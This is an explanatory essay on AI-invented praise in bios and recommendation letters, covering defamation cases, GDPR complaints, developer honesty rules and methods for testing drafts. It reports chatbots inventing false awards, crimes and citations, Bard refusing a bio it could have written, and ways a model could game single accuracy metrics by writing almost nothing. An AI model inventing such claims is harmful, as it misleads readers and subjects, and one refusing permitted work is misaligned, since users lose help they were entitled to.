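The 1967 test depends on what somebody knew. Spahn could not have sued a model, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to know that a sentence was false. In CJR's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024), the law professor RonNell Andersen Jones points out that the fault rules in defamation assume a human speaker with a human state of mind. A court would therefore have to look at the company that made the model or the person who published the draft.

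Recent defamation cases are useful here because public figures who sue for defamation must meet much the same test, which American lawyers call "actual malice". All the cases below concern accusations. Quinn Emanuel, Judge Adams and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) report these latest steps:

| Case | False statement | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | a radio host faced a claim of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
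| Starbuck v. Meta | an activist joined the January 6 riot | settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | a state sued a company for deceptive practices | returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | the same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | an author was serving life for murder | part survived in September 2026; amended complaint in October |

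*Walters* is the only one of these cases in which a court has ruled on the evidence. Mark Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent for releasing ChatGPT knowing it would invent things. The Georgia court disagreed, holding that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. An expert witness also testified that OpenAI had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not rebut this. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the decision offers only limited lessons because the case was so weak. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

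A developer could make the same argument if the subject of a bio brought a claim like Spahn's. Shapiro knew which scenes he had made up, while a developer knows that some bios will contain false awards but usually not which ones.

That changes if the subject complains. In the CJR article, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a company shows reckless disregard for the truth if it learns that its program is producing a specific falsehood and does nothing. Starbuck says he warned Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two letters from him in 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Judge Adams let his claim proceed partly because of these warnings.

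Her ruling is weaker support for Volokh's theory than it may seem. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and she had not seen the letters. She even declined to rule out two statements that Starbuck says Google's own AI gave him, though a chatbot could have invented both: that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him, and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

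The *Keene* case shows another difficulty with warnings. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says he complained to Google twice in May 2025, and again after June 27, about statements that he was serving a life sentence. According to his legal complaint, Google apologised privately, but its AI repeated the life sentence in June 2026 and called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. A court may have to decide whether his complaints about the life sentence put Google on notice of the "kingpin" claim. Someone who reports a false Nobel Prize would face the same problem if the model credited her with a false MacArthur grant the following month.

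The requester who publishes a draft is in a position closer to Shapiro's. Reyes's colleague wrote the notes and knows they mention no award. If he sees "award-winning" in the draft, has no reason to think it true and publishes it anyway, he has disregarded the truth much as Shapiro did with the medal. Quinn Emanuel points out that the chat preserves the evidence, because it records the user's request and the model's response.

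If he never reads the draft, he has been careless, but recklessness usually requires that the person had serious doubts. His lawyer would say he trusted the model, and the other side would reply that everyone who uses a chatbot knows it makes things up. The AI cases above don't settle this because they are against the companies, not the users.

The New York statute wouldn't cover many such drafts anyway, because it applies only to advertising and trade. A bio on a company's sales page might qualify, but a few words at a staff event probably wouldn't. The subject's written consent would also prevent a claim under the statute, so the colleague has a legal reason, besides courtesy, to show Reyes the text first.

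### Warnings and publication

Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and such warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*. The journalist Frederick Riehl, the only person known to have received the false claim, had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and worked out within about 90 minutes that this claim was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.

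The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that a warning should matter less, because users who accept a disclaimer can't give up the rights of the people the chatbot describes. A newspaper can't escape a libel suit by adding that its accusation might be inaccurate, and the article argues that the same rule should apply to AI companies. The judges in *Starbuck* and *Keene* postponed the question because they did not yet know which warnings users had seen.

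The person who requests a bio or letter usually sees the warning in the chat window, but the audience or hiring committee sees only the finished text. The reasoning in *Walters* would therefore not fit these readers, who have no reason to suspect that a model wrote the sentence about the award. The same reasoning could even count against the requester, who saw the warning and published the claim without checking it.

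Defamation also requires publication to someone other than the subject. If a court treats the developer as the speaker, showing the text to a single user who is not the subject can be enough. But when people ask for their own bios, nobody else sees the false claim until they pass it on, and then they are the ones who publish it. Defamation law therefore offers almost no help to a person who pastes an award invented by a chatbot into his own company profile and later has to explain it.

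Courts have not fully settled who counts as the speaker of AI-generated text. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from liability for content that others provide, and Quinn Emanuel considers it an open question whether this covers text that a company's own model generates. ASIS International reports that a German court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as new statements by Google rather than a list of other people's links. Google said it would appeal, according to Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*.

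### Readers of recommendation letters

A reader misled by a recommendation letter has to rely on a different kind of law. The leading California case began with three glowing references for Robert Gadams, a school administrator. Officials in three districts where he had worked sent them to a college placement office, on forms stating that the information would go to prospective employers. One official wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend Mr. Gadams for any position!"

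A fourth district hired him as a vice principal. A 13-year-old student there, Randi W., alleged that he molested her in his office. She also alleged that all three referees had known of earlier complaints about his sexual behaviour towards students, and that two of the districts had pressed him to resign.

The California Supreme Court had to decide only whether she could sue if all this was true, and Justice Chin (1997) wrote in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist* that she could. The letter writers had not mentioned the complaints, but the court held that their unreserved praise implied that Gadams was safe with students, which made the letters misleading half-truths. The writers could have avoided liability by disclosing everything relevant, or by confirming only basic details such as dates of employment.

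The court relied on two general principles about false statements that lead to physical harm. One covers people who know that a statement is false or that they lack the knowledge they claim to have. The other covers people who don't take reasonable care to check their information. Both could apply to a letter that a model drafted. A manager who signs "I watched her lead the change" but joined the hospital three years after the change is claiming knowledge he lacks. If he signs without reading the letter, he may have failed to take reasonable care.

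Suppose a model falsely writes in Reyes's letter that she is qualified to prepare chemotherapy drugs, her manager signs it, and a new hospital gives her that work because of it. If she injures a patient because she lacks the training, the patient could argue that the manager should have foreseen the danger. The patient would not need to have read the letter, because in *Randi W.* it was enough that the school district relied on the references.

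The argument would still be harder to win than Randi W.'s. Her case rested on what the referees allegedly knew about a dangerous man, but Reyes's manager may not have known that the qualification was false. Courts elsewhere may also reject the argument. Chin cited a New York decision that a recommendation could not support a negligence claim when someone else was responsible for the hiring.

The biggest limit is that the duty to third parties depends on a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. The court held that a letter writer owes third parties no such duty without an injury or some special relationship. It accepted that employers might stop writing references if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The case therefore doesn't help a rival who loses a job because of another candidate's invented award. An ordinary fraud claim would probably fail too, because the person suing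 must have relied on the false statement, and the rival never saw it. The employer who read the letter did rely on it, but would normally have to show that the signer knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

### Professional advertising rules

Some professions forbid false advertising even when it causes no loss. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.1, which US states use as a template for their own rules, forbids lawyers from making false or misleading statements about themselves or their services. A statement breaks the rule if it misrepresents something material or leaves out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled.

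This rule fits invented praise much better than defamation law does. If a chatbot adds a false "litigator of the year" award to a lawyer's web page, nobody has to show that the award damaged a reputation or attracted a client. Exaggeration can also break the rule, for example if the page calls a lawyer who gave one guest lecture a professor of law. According to the official commentary, an unsubstantiated comparison with other lawyers may mislead if it is specific enough to sound provable. That would cover some phrases that look like opinions, such as "one of the three best tax lawyers in Ohio".

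Breaking the rule leads to professional discipline, not compensation for the people misled. The rule covers only what lawyers say about themselves and their services, so it does not apply to a reference a lawyer writes for a departing secretary.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that handle personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Neither provision requires damage to reputation, so both cover flattering errors such as an invented doctorate.

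The rules are easiest to apply to an organisation that publishes a bio. If a company's website lists a prize that an employee didn't win, she can ask the company to remove it, and the company only has to edit a page. The rules are much harder to apply to the maker of a model, because the false claim may not be stored anywhere as a separate record. The model may include it in one answer and leave it out of the next.

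In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (The Star, 2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that correction was impossible. If regulators decide that an error as harmless as a wrong birthday breaks the accuracy rule, it will be hard to argue that crediting someone with a prize they didn't win is allowed.

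Regulators have been slow to decide noyb's case against OpenAI. The Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case, which went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's page on the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about 19 months after filing.

The group filed a second complaint in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely described a user as the murderer of two of his children. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the statement and adjust the model to prevent inaccurate results. noyb (2025) argued in the complaint that OpenAI's Irish office was probably a formality and did not control the model. The DPC nevertheless took the lead on the case in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. Complaints can also end without a ruling.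 The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026) documents a Dutch complaint against OpenAI that the parties settled and the complainant withdrew.

Even a clear victory for noyb might do little about invented praise, because only the person described has the right to correction. A rival can't demand that OpenAI correct a false claim that someone else won an award, and a person who likes the false claim won't ask. Regulators could enforce the general duty of accuracy without a request from that person, but they would first need to learn of the error.

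## What should a model do when asked to praise someone it knows little about?

A model that has only four facts about a pharmacist can ask the requester for more, search the web or write something shorter, rather than invent a prize or refuse to write. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that are relevant to this choice, but neither company's honesty rules mention bios or recommendation letters, so applying them to these texts requires some interpretation.

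### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, admit when it lacks knowledge and avoid sounding more confident than it is. It should not create false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Askell and colleagues also reject vagueness meant to placate people and say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

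OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) gave its models several instructions that apply to promotional writing:

- By default, do not mislead the user or third parties. The audience for a speaker introduction is a third party.
- Leave out a detail you are unsure of if the answer doesn't need it.
- Do not let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question. By this standard, "a bio of X" and "an introduction for the award-winning X" should contain the same awards.
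- When someone asks you to edit a text, change only what they asked you to change. A request to polish a bio doesn't permit turning "teaches a course" into "professor".

The second instruction covers most invented praise, because an introduction rarely needs to mention a prize. OpenAI also ranked possible answers, from best to worst, as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Leaving a claim out of a bio amounts to giving no answer, so it ranks above making a false claim. The ranking has no numbers, but if mentioning a false prize does nine times as much harm as mentioning a real one does good, the model should mention a prize only when it is more than 90% sure the person won it.

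However, one example in the same document approves of an answer with invented details. A user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. The approved answer offers several versions, one of which lists cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, although the user named no products. OpenAI marks a plain announcement of the discount as a violation because it only repeats what the user provided. The example is fairly harmless because a baker would immediately notice a product the shop doesn't sell. But a model that learns from it to add plausible details to promotional copy could also add them to a description of someone's career.

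OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the Spec has been reorganised around five values, including honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 instructions are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's intentions.

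OpenAI's Model Spec is a better guide to how the company wants its models to behave than to how they actually behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present tests to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

### Whose claim is it?

Some people would say a model asserts nothing when it drafts an introduction. A speechwriter who writes "I grew up on a farm" for a politician isn't claiming to have grown up on a farm. The requester chooses to deliver the words, so the requester is responsible for any falsehood in them.

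Askell and colleagues provide some support for this view. They distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it argues for something it doesn't believe. Their honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, and they treat helping with somebody else's misleading text as a question about harm.

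The opposing view is that the requester often can't tell which details the model invented, and that readers will take them as facts. This argument seems stronger, because the exception for performative assertions depends on what both sides know. When a draft calls Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, "a dedicated colleague", the requester knows that the model has never met her and is suggesting an opinion he could adopt. When it calls her "award-winning", he can't tell whether the model found an award or made one up, and he may well assume it found one. If the award is invented, the model has misled him by giving him the draft, even though the introduction becomes his own speech when he reads it out.

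The speechwriter comparison also supports this side. A speechwriter who invented a war record and put it in a speech without telling the politician would lose the job, even though the politician delivered the speech.

No one asked for the award either, and Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. OpenAI let users override the rule against lying, but only explicitly, and "Make her sound impressive" is not an explicit instruction to invent a prize. The 2025 Spec allows a model to make up government statistics for a satirical article because nobody expects those to be true, but people do expect a bio to be true.

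Requesters should check their drafts, as a defender of the first view could argue, because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A requester who doesn't check may face legal trouble. But people miss a lot when they check, as Takano's human review of résumés showed.

The first view is most convincing when the requester knows that Reyes has no award and asks the model to mention one anyway, because the lie is then clearly his. But the model would still be helping to deceive an audience that hasn't agreed to it, and Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to produce deceptive texts or help people who want to produce them. The best response is probably to write the rest of the introduction and tell him plainly that it leaves out the award.

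### Three requests

The two views differ least when someone asks for their own bio. Reyes knows whether she has won a prize and can delete a false one in seconds. The model can also accept what she says about herself without asking for proof. Askell and colleagues point out that a user who supplies false information takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. Even so, the model shouldn't invent achievements. She may miss them when she skims the draft, or she may like being called "professor" and persuade herself that it is close enough.

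A colleague who introduces Reyes can judge whether she is dedicated, but he may have no idea whether she has spoken at national conferences. If the model's draft mentions conferences, he may assume that the model found them online, and Reyes, who could correct him, isn't in the conversation. Treating the introduction as his own speech doesn't help, because he can't vouch for a claim without knowing where it came from.

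The first view fails most clearly for a letter about a stranger. Suppose a hospital director who has never worked with Reyes agrees to recommend her and gives a model only her name. If the letter is the director's speech, it can contain only what the director knows, which is almost nothing. The model can't supply the missing observations, because the reader wants the director's and the director has none. It could draft a short letter confirming her dates of employment from hospital records, or suggest that someone who has supervised her write the letter instead.

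The model can propose wording and opinions for the requester to accept or reject, but the facts have to come from the requester or from a source the model can name.

### What each response costs

| Response | Most useful for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for facts | letters, and people with little about them online | the requester has to wait and answer questions |
| Search | people with a public record | takes time, and may find a namesake or an old bio |
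| Write only from the notes | short introductions | the text is shorter and may be plain |
| Leave marked blanks | details that only the signer knows | the text isn't ready to use |
| List unverified points beside the text | claims that a search found but couldn't confirm | the requester has to check them |
| Decline | requests with nothing true to build on | the requester gets no draft |

OpenAI advised models to look for missing information in the conversation or in trusted sources before asking the user. That order works better for a well-known speaker than for Reyes, because a search for a hospital pharmacist will probably find little, and some of it may be about another Dana Reyes. Her colleague could answer the same question in one line, and a search can't find what a manager saw her do.

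The 2025 Spec also contains advice for and against asking first. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the approved answer is a request for memories and the qualities she would like to mention, and the rejected one is a gushing card that would suit any husband. Elsewhere OpenAI preferred a complete, usable text, such as a finished email, to a partial one, and warned that trivial questions waste people's time. As a compromise, it suggested starting on the work and asking at the same time. For an introduction, that means writing a short draft from the notes and putting one or two questions underneath. A requester in a hurry can use the draft as it is.

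A recommendation letter is different because the details the model lacks are the most important ones, and a smooth draft can hide their absence. Blanks work well here, since one left in by mistake would be embarrassing but wouldn't mislead anyone. Their wording matters because a blank like "[name of award]" implies that there is an award, and the signer may come up with one. "[something you saw her do]" is better because it calls for a detail that only the signer can provide.

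Sometimes nobody is there to answer the model's questions. If a company's software requests 500 staff bios and posts them straight to a website, a question or note from the model could end up on the page. OpenAI told its models not to ask clarifying questions in such settings and to return exactly what the software asked for. The model then has to write from only the facts it was given, and some of the bios will be two sentences long. A company that finds them too short can collect more facts from its staff.

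### When Bard declined

Refusing to write also has drawbacks. Daniel M. Russell, a computer scientist from Google, asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard, for a 500-word biography of himself. Bard replied that it did not have enough information about him, but the first 26 results of a Google search for his name and profession were about him.

Bard's reply may have accurately described what the model had learned, but it was little use to anyone who wanted a bio of a man they could easily have found with a search. Bard's caution also didn't prevent errors in the bios it did write. Russell found that it wrote bios only of very well-known people, and its bio of the technology journalist Kara Swisher got several details wrong. All five bios he tried contained blunders.

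GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, did write his bio, and about half of it was correct. When he asked for accuracy and citations, the facts changed but the bio didn't improve, and the cited works often didn't support the claims. This may not have been better than a refusal, because a user has to check every sentence of a 500-word bio that is half false, but after a refusal can go straight to a search engine. Either chatbot would have done better to search first and write a shorter bio from what it found. These are one man's tests of early products, so they illustrate excessive caution but don't show how often current models decline.

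A model can also be too cautious without refusing. It may write "a professional with a range of experience", which contains no false claims but gives the audience no information. Reyes's colleague would have to start again, even though his notes contain four good facts.

### Hedges and notes

A model that isn't sure of a fact can write "I think" or "she may have" in an ordinary answer, but such hedges work badly in an introduction that someone else will read aloud. If a colleague introduces "Dana Reyes, who may have won several awards", the audience will wonder why he didn't ask her. They will take the model's doubt for his, and it may even sound like an insult. Some listeners will also remember only the awards, so a false claim can still mislead them.

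Hedging may do more damage in a recommendation letter. A committee may read "as far as I am aware, she is reliable" as a tactful warning, even if the signer admires the candidate.

A note beside the text avoids these problems because it reaches the person who can resolve the model's doubt. OpenAI's rule of thumb was to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The colleague can phone Reyes and ask about awards. If the doubt appeared in the introduction itself, the audience couldn't resolve it and might think less of her.

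People may copy a draft without the note that comes with it, so the draft has to be safe to use alone. Putting "award-winning" in the draft and "please verify the award" in the note is worse than leaving the award out, because someone could publish the draft without checking the claim. A doubtful claim should stay in the note until the requester confirms it.

Some statements about the limits of the signer's knowledge belong in a letter. The committee can infer from "I have supervised her since 2022" what the signer could have seen. This is a fact about the signer and casts no doubt on the candidate.

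### The Dana Reyes introduction, corrected

The original draft contained six checkable claims, and the colleague's notes supported only two. This version keeps to the notes:

> I'm delighted to introduce Dana Reyes, a dedicated colleague who has been at the county hospital since 2014. In 2019 she led the move to barcode dispensing. She speaks Portuguese with patients and teaches an evening course at a college. Please give her a warm welcome.

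It is ten words longer than the original and makes four checkable claims about Reyes, all of them supported. The changes are as follows:

| Original | Corrected version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "award-winning" | removed | the notes mention no award |
| "which cut errors by 40%" | removed | the notes contain no figures, and leading the project is impressive enough |
| "professor" | "teaches an evening course at a college" | the notes give a course but no title |
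| "has spoken at national conferences" | removed | the notes mention no conferences |
| "a dedicated colleague" | kept, but moved to the opening | it now follows "I'm delighted", so listeners hear it as the speaker's opinion |
| nothing | "speaks Portuguese with patients" | it is true, and few other introductions would include it |
| nothing | "I'm delighted" and "a warm welcome" | they add warmth without adding a claim about her career |

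Mentioning that the pharmacist speaks Portuguese with patients probably helps the introduction more than the false award did, because it gives the audience someone they can picture, whereas "award-winning" could describe thousands of people. The draft doesn't call Portuguese the patients' own language, because the notes don't mention whether it is.

The corrected version doesn't call her a pharmacist either, because none of the four notes gives her job. Barcode dispensing makes it a good guess, but she could be a pharmacy technician or a manager, and a wrong job title would be an awkward mistake in front of her coworkers. The model can raise this in a short note below the draft:

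> I used only your four notes. What is her job title? "Dedicated" is my suggestion, so you can change it if you would describe her differently. If you remember a time she helped you or a patient, one sentence about it would make this more personal.

The note could also include a question about awards, but that might send the colleague looking for credentials when a story would serve him better. The draft takes under half a minute to read aloud. If the organisers have given him three minutes, he will need to supply more material, because the model can't fill that time from four facts without padding or invention.

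## How can promotional writing be tested for invented praise?

Evaluators have to check each claim in a piece of promotional writing and record whether the false ones flatter the subject. They also have to notice when a model avoids errors by writing almost nothing.

### A test in seven steps

1. Choose the subjects. Most can be fictional people with a complete file each, and the rest volunteers who check their own bios. Some should have many honours, because a model can't understate the record of someone who has won nothing.
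2. Fix the notes. List the facts the model will receive, then list plausible things that are absent, such as a prize or a professorship. For letters, the notes should also cover what the signer saw and when.
3. Request several genres from the same notes, such as a plain bio, a speaker introduction and a recommendation letter. Word each request once neutrally and once with a phrase such as "our distinguished colleague". "Award-winning" would be a poor choice, because the request would then supply the award.
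4. Split each draft into separate claims.
5. Set aside evaluative praise.
6. Check every remaining claim against the notes and, for real people, against other reliable records.
7. Label each unsupported claim as flattering, neutral or harmful, depending on whether it makes the subject look better, no different or worse to the reader. Two people who don't know which model wrote the draft should do this separately.

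The list of absent items comes from Takano, who also kept some of those items out of every job advertisement, so the advertisement could not have prompted them when they appeared in a résumé. In one set of rewrites made with ordinary instructions, these items appeared about 35 times per 100 rewrites.

Forty subjects, three genres, two wordings and three repeats would produce 720 drafts. But drafts about the same person tend to share errors, so the number of subjects matters more than the number of drafts. Even if a model invents no praise for any of the 40, it could still do so for up to about 7% of similar people, at 95% confidence.

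### Which claims can be checked?

One sentence can mix a fact with an opinion, as in "She led the move to barcode dispensing, showing her deep commitment to patients." The annotator guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) separate the two by counting a claim as verifiable if it is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. By that standard, it is verifiable that she led the move to barcode dispensing, but not that this showed a deep commitment to patients.

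Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, automated this separation. Their method, VeriScore, has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and lists the verifiable claims. Each should describe a single event or state. The model skips opinions, advice and fiction.
2. The software searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results.
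3. A language model decides whether the results support the claim.
4. A formula combines accuracy with the amount of correct information.

If a text contains $C$ verifiable claims and the search results support $S$ of them, the formula is:

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision, and $R$ measures whether a text contains enough supported claims. $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for the maximum $R$. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims in all the models' answers, which was 26 for biographies. A text with no supported claims scores zero.

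In 2024, the best model tested, GPT-4o, scored 56.7 out of 100 on biographies and 86.7 on a set of general factual prompts. Models' rankings sometimes differed between kinds of writing, which is a good reason to test several genres. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported biography scores of 43.5 for Qwen3-14B and 48.2 for Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training in *Only Say What You Know*. Both are small open models, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

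VeriScore's method of splitting text into claims is more useful for promotional writing than its Google search. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to those of an earlier tool in 334 of 360 comparisons. But when people used the search results to judge 320 claims, they found 55% supported and about 3% contradicted, and could not settle the other 42%. Claims about achievements were among the hard ones, such as the claim that a championship win had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists. A search can confirm the win, but it can hardly show how the win affected his reputation.

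If the model writes from a fixed set of notes, a test can keep VeriScore's first step, which extracts verifiable claims, and then check those claims against the notes instead of Google search results. Someone should still read a sample of the phrases that the first step skipped, because a model may mistake "award-winning" for an opinion.

### Does the draft keep to the notes?

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, measures how well models keep to a document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to use only that document. The tasks include answering questions, summarising and rewriting.

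Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the scoring in December 2025. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer separately. An answer fails if even one claim that needs support has none in the document or the request. The judges also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons. The final score is the average share of answers that pass:

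| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time, and GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older GPT-5. The models used as judges also make many mistakes. On 320 answers that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. About 79% of those answers were fully supported, so a judge that passed every answer would have scored higher than both without catching any errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers.

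FACTS Grounding can't replace a test of promotional writing, because Jacovi and colleagues removed creative-writing tasks and the pass-or-fail verdict is the same for one wrong year as for four invented honours. The benchmark does show that a test needs to penalise vagueness, which matters even more for bios because flattering language can hide how little a bio contains.

### Three measures

The three measures proposed here are not established standards. An error means a checkable claim without support:

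$$\text{unsupported-praise rate} = \frac{\text{flattering claims without support}}{\text{all checkable claims}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supplied facts used correctly}}{\text{all supplied facts}}$$

$$\text{direction} = \frac{\text{flattering errors} - \text{harmful errors}}{\text{all errors}}$$

The direction score runs from −1, when every error is harmful, to 1, when every error is flattering. Omitted facts lower the coverage score but don't count as errors.

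The original introduction for Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, and the corrected version score as follows:

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-praise rate | 4/6 = 67% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Coverage | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Direction | (4 − 0)/4 = 1 | no errors to score |

The original loses coverage for the missing Portuguese and for the evening course, which it doesn't report correctly.

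Four errors are too few to establish a pattern, so direction is more useful over many drafts. If a model makes ten errors, of which six are flattering, one is harmful and three are neutral, its direction is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Leaving out the neutral errors would give 5/7, or 0.71, but a model that made 99 neutral errors and one flattering one would then get the maximum score.

Almost any false claim about a rare honour is flattering, so errors that lean towards flattery don't prove that a model tends to flatter. Comparing versions of the same request is more informative. If the errors lean further towards flattery when "distinguished" is added, the wording has probably pushed the model towards praise.

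### How to game a single measure

A developer who looks at only one of these numbers could choose a bad model:

| Draft about Reyes | Unsupported-praise rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Please welcome Dana Reyes, a dedicated colleague." | no checkable claims | 0% |
| "Dana Reyes has been at the county hospital since 2014." | 0% | 25% |
| all four facts and ten invented prizes | 10/14 = 71% | 100% |

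Direction is just as easy to game, since a model that invents a criminal conviction for every invented prize scores a perfectly balanced zero.

Merging the measures into one number doesn't solve the problem. With $K$ set to 4, the number of facts in the notes, VeriScore's formula gives 0.4 to both the original draft, which contains four false claims, and the single sentence about the county hospital, which contains none.

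This trade-off also occurs in real training. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), rewarding a small Llama-based model only for factual accuracy raised the supported share of its writing from 24% to 47%, but lowered its coverage of the expected content from 23% to 14%. Rewarding another small model, Qwen3-4B, only for coverage raised its coverage from 27% to 42%, but lowered the supported share from 15% to 8%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because rewarding Qwen3-4B only for accuracy did not reduce its coverage.

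The way a checker splits claims can also change the unsupported-praise rate. If it splits the two true statements in the original draft into eight overlapping claims, the rate falls from 4/6 to 4/12 for the same text. Song and colleagues found an earlier tool making this kind of mistake with a museum, which it listed separately as a place, a museum and one of the best museums of its kind. Reporting the number of unsupported flattering claims per draft avoids this problem, because that number stays at four when the true statements are split.

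Refusals need a separate count because they contain no false claims. A developer could set a maximum rate of unsupported praise, discard the models that exceed it, and compare the rest by coverage.

Coverage also has a weakness, since not every fact belongs in a 30-second introduction. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights each fact by its relevance to the request and its importance to the topic. If the barcode project has a weight of 1 and Reyes's other three facts have 0.5 each, the original draft covers 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%. The researchers should set the weights before they see any drafts, or they may unintentionally favour one model.

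### Who knows the truth?

| Source of truth | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | can spot errors about unrecorded events | takes time, and may judge flattering errors leniently |
| Wikipedia | covers many notable people | leaves many claims unsettled and most people out |
| A file on a fictional person | complete, so nothing else is true | can't test what a model knows about real people |

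The person being described can recognise errors that no database would reveal. When models credited Monperrus with tools that other people had written, he knew at once. But a subject may prefer an impressive error to a dull fact, so someone else should label each error as flattering or unflattering. The signer of a recommendation letter should also check it, because the subject may not know what the signer remembers.

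Checking claims against Wikipedia takes less work, but it often can't distinguish a false claim from an unrecorded one. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Where the subject had a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects, even though the model had chosen them as worth an encyclopedia article.

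The evidence used to check a text can affect its score as much as the model that wrote it. Jafari and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the same 183 people as the FActScore study and measured a precision of only 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the older ChatGPT in that study. The gap probably reflects differences in evidence and scoring more than differences between the models.

Using fictional people avoids these problems because their files can be complete. *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) describes 2,249 of them, including scientists, musicians, spies and mountaineers, with an average of about 20 details each. A language model proposed most of the details and human raters corrected them. The model then wrote biographies from the corrected lists, and raters edited these or rejected them as beyond repair, which happened to 43%. The finished biographies used 86% of the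 listed details, compared with 44% for the real Wikipedia biographies in WikiBio.

When a test uses invented people, a model can get a detail right only from the file or by luck, unless it has trained on the test. Newer models may have trained on *SynthBio*, which has been public since 2021. A new test should therefore use newly invented people and keep some of them private, as FACTS Grounding does with half of its requests. Its designers should also check that the names don't belong to real people, because a model with web search may otherwise find a namesake's prizes.

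The results for fictional people may not carry over to real ones, so the test includes volunteers to check this. A model that adds nothing to the facts in an invented pharmacist's file may still add a famous paper to the bio of a real researcher whose name appeared in its training data.

### Consent and privacy

Volunteers should agree in writing before anyone sends their career details to an AI company. They also need to know that the drafts may contain false statements about them, including harmful ones, and that they can withdraw. To use a real recommendation letter, researchers need permission from the signer as well as the candidate, since it may contain confidential opinions. Researchers shouldn't use private individuals' details in tests without asking them, even if those details are online.

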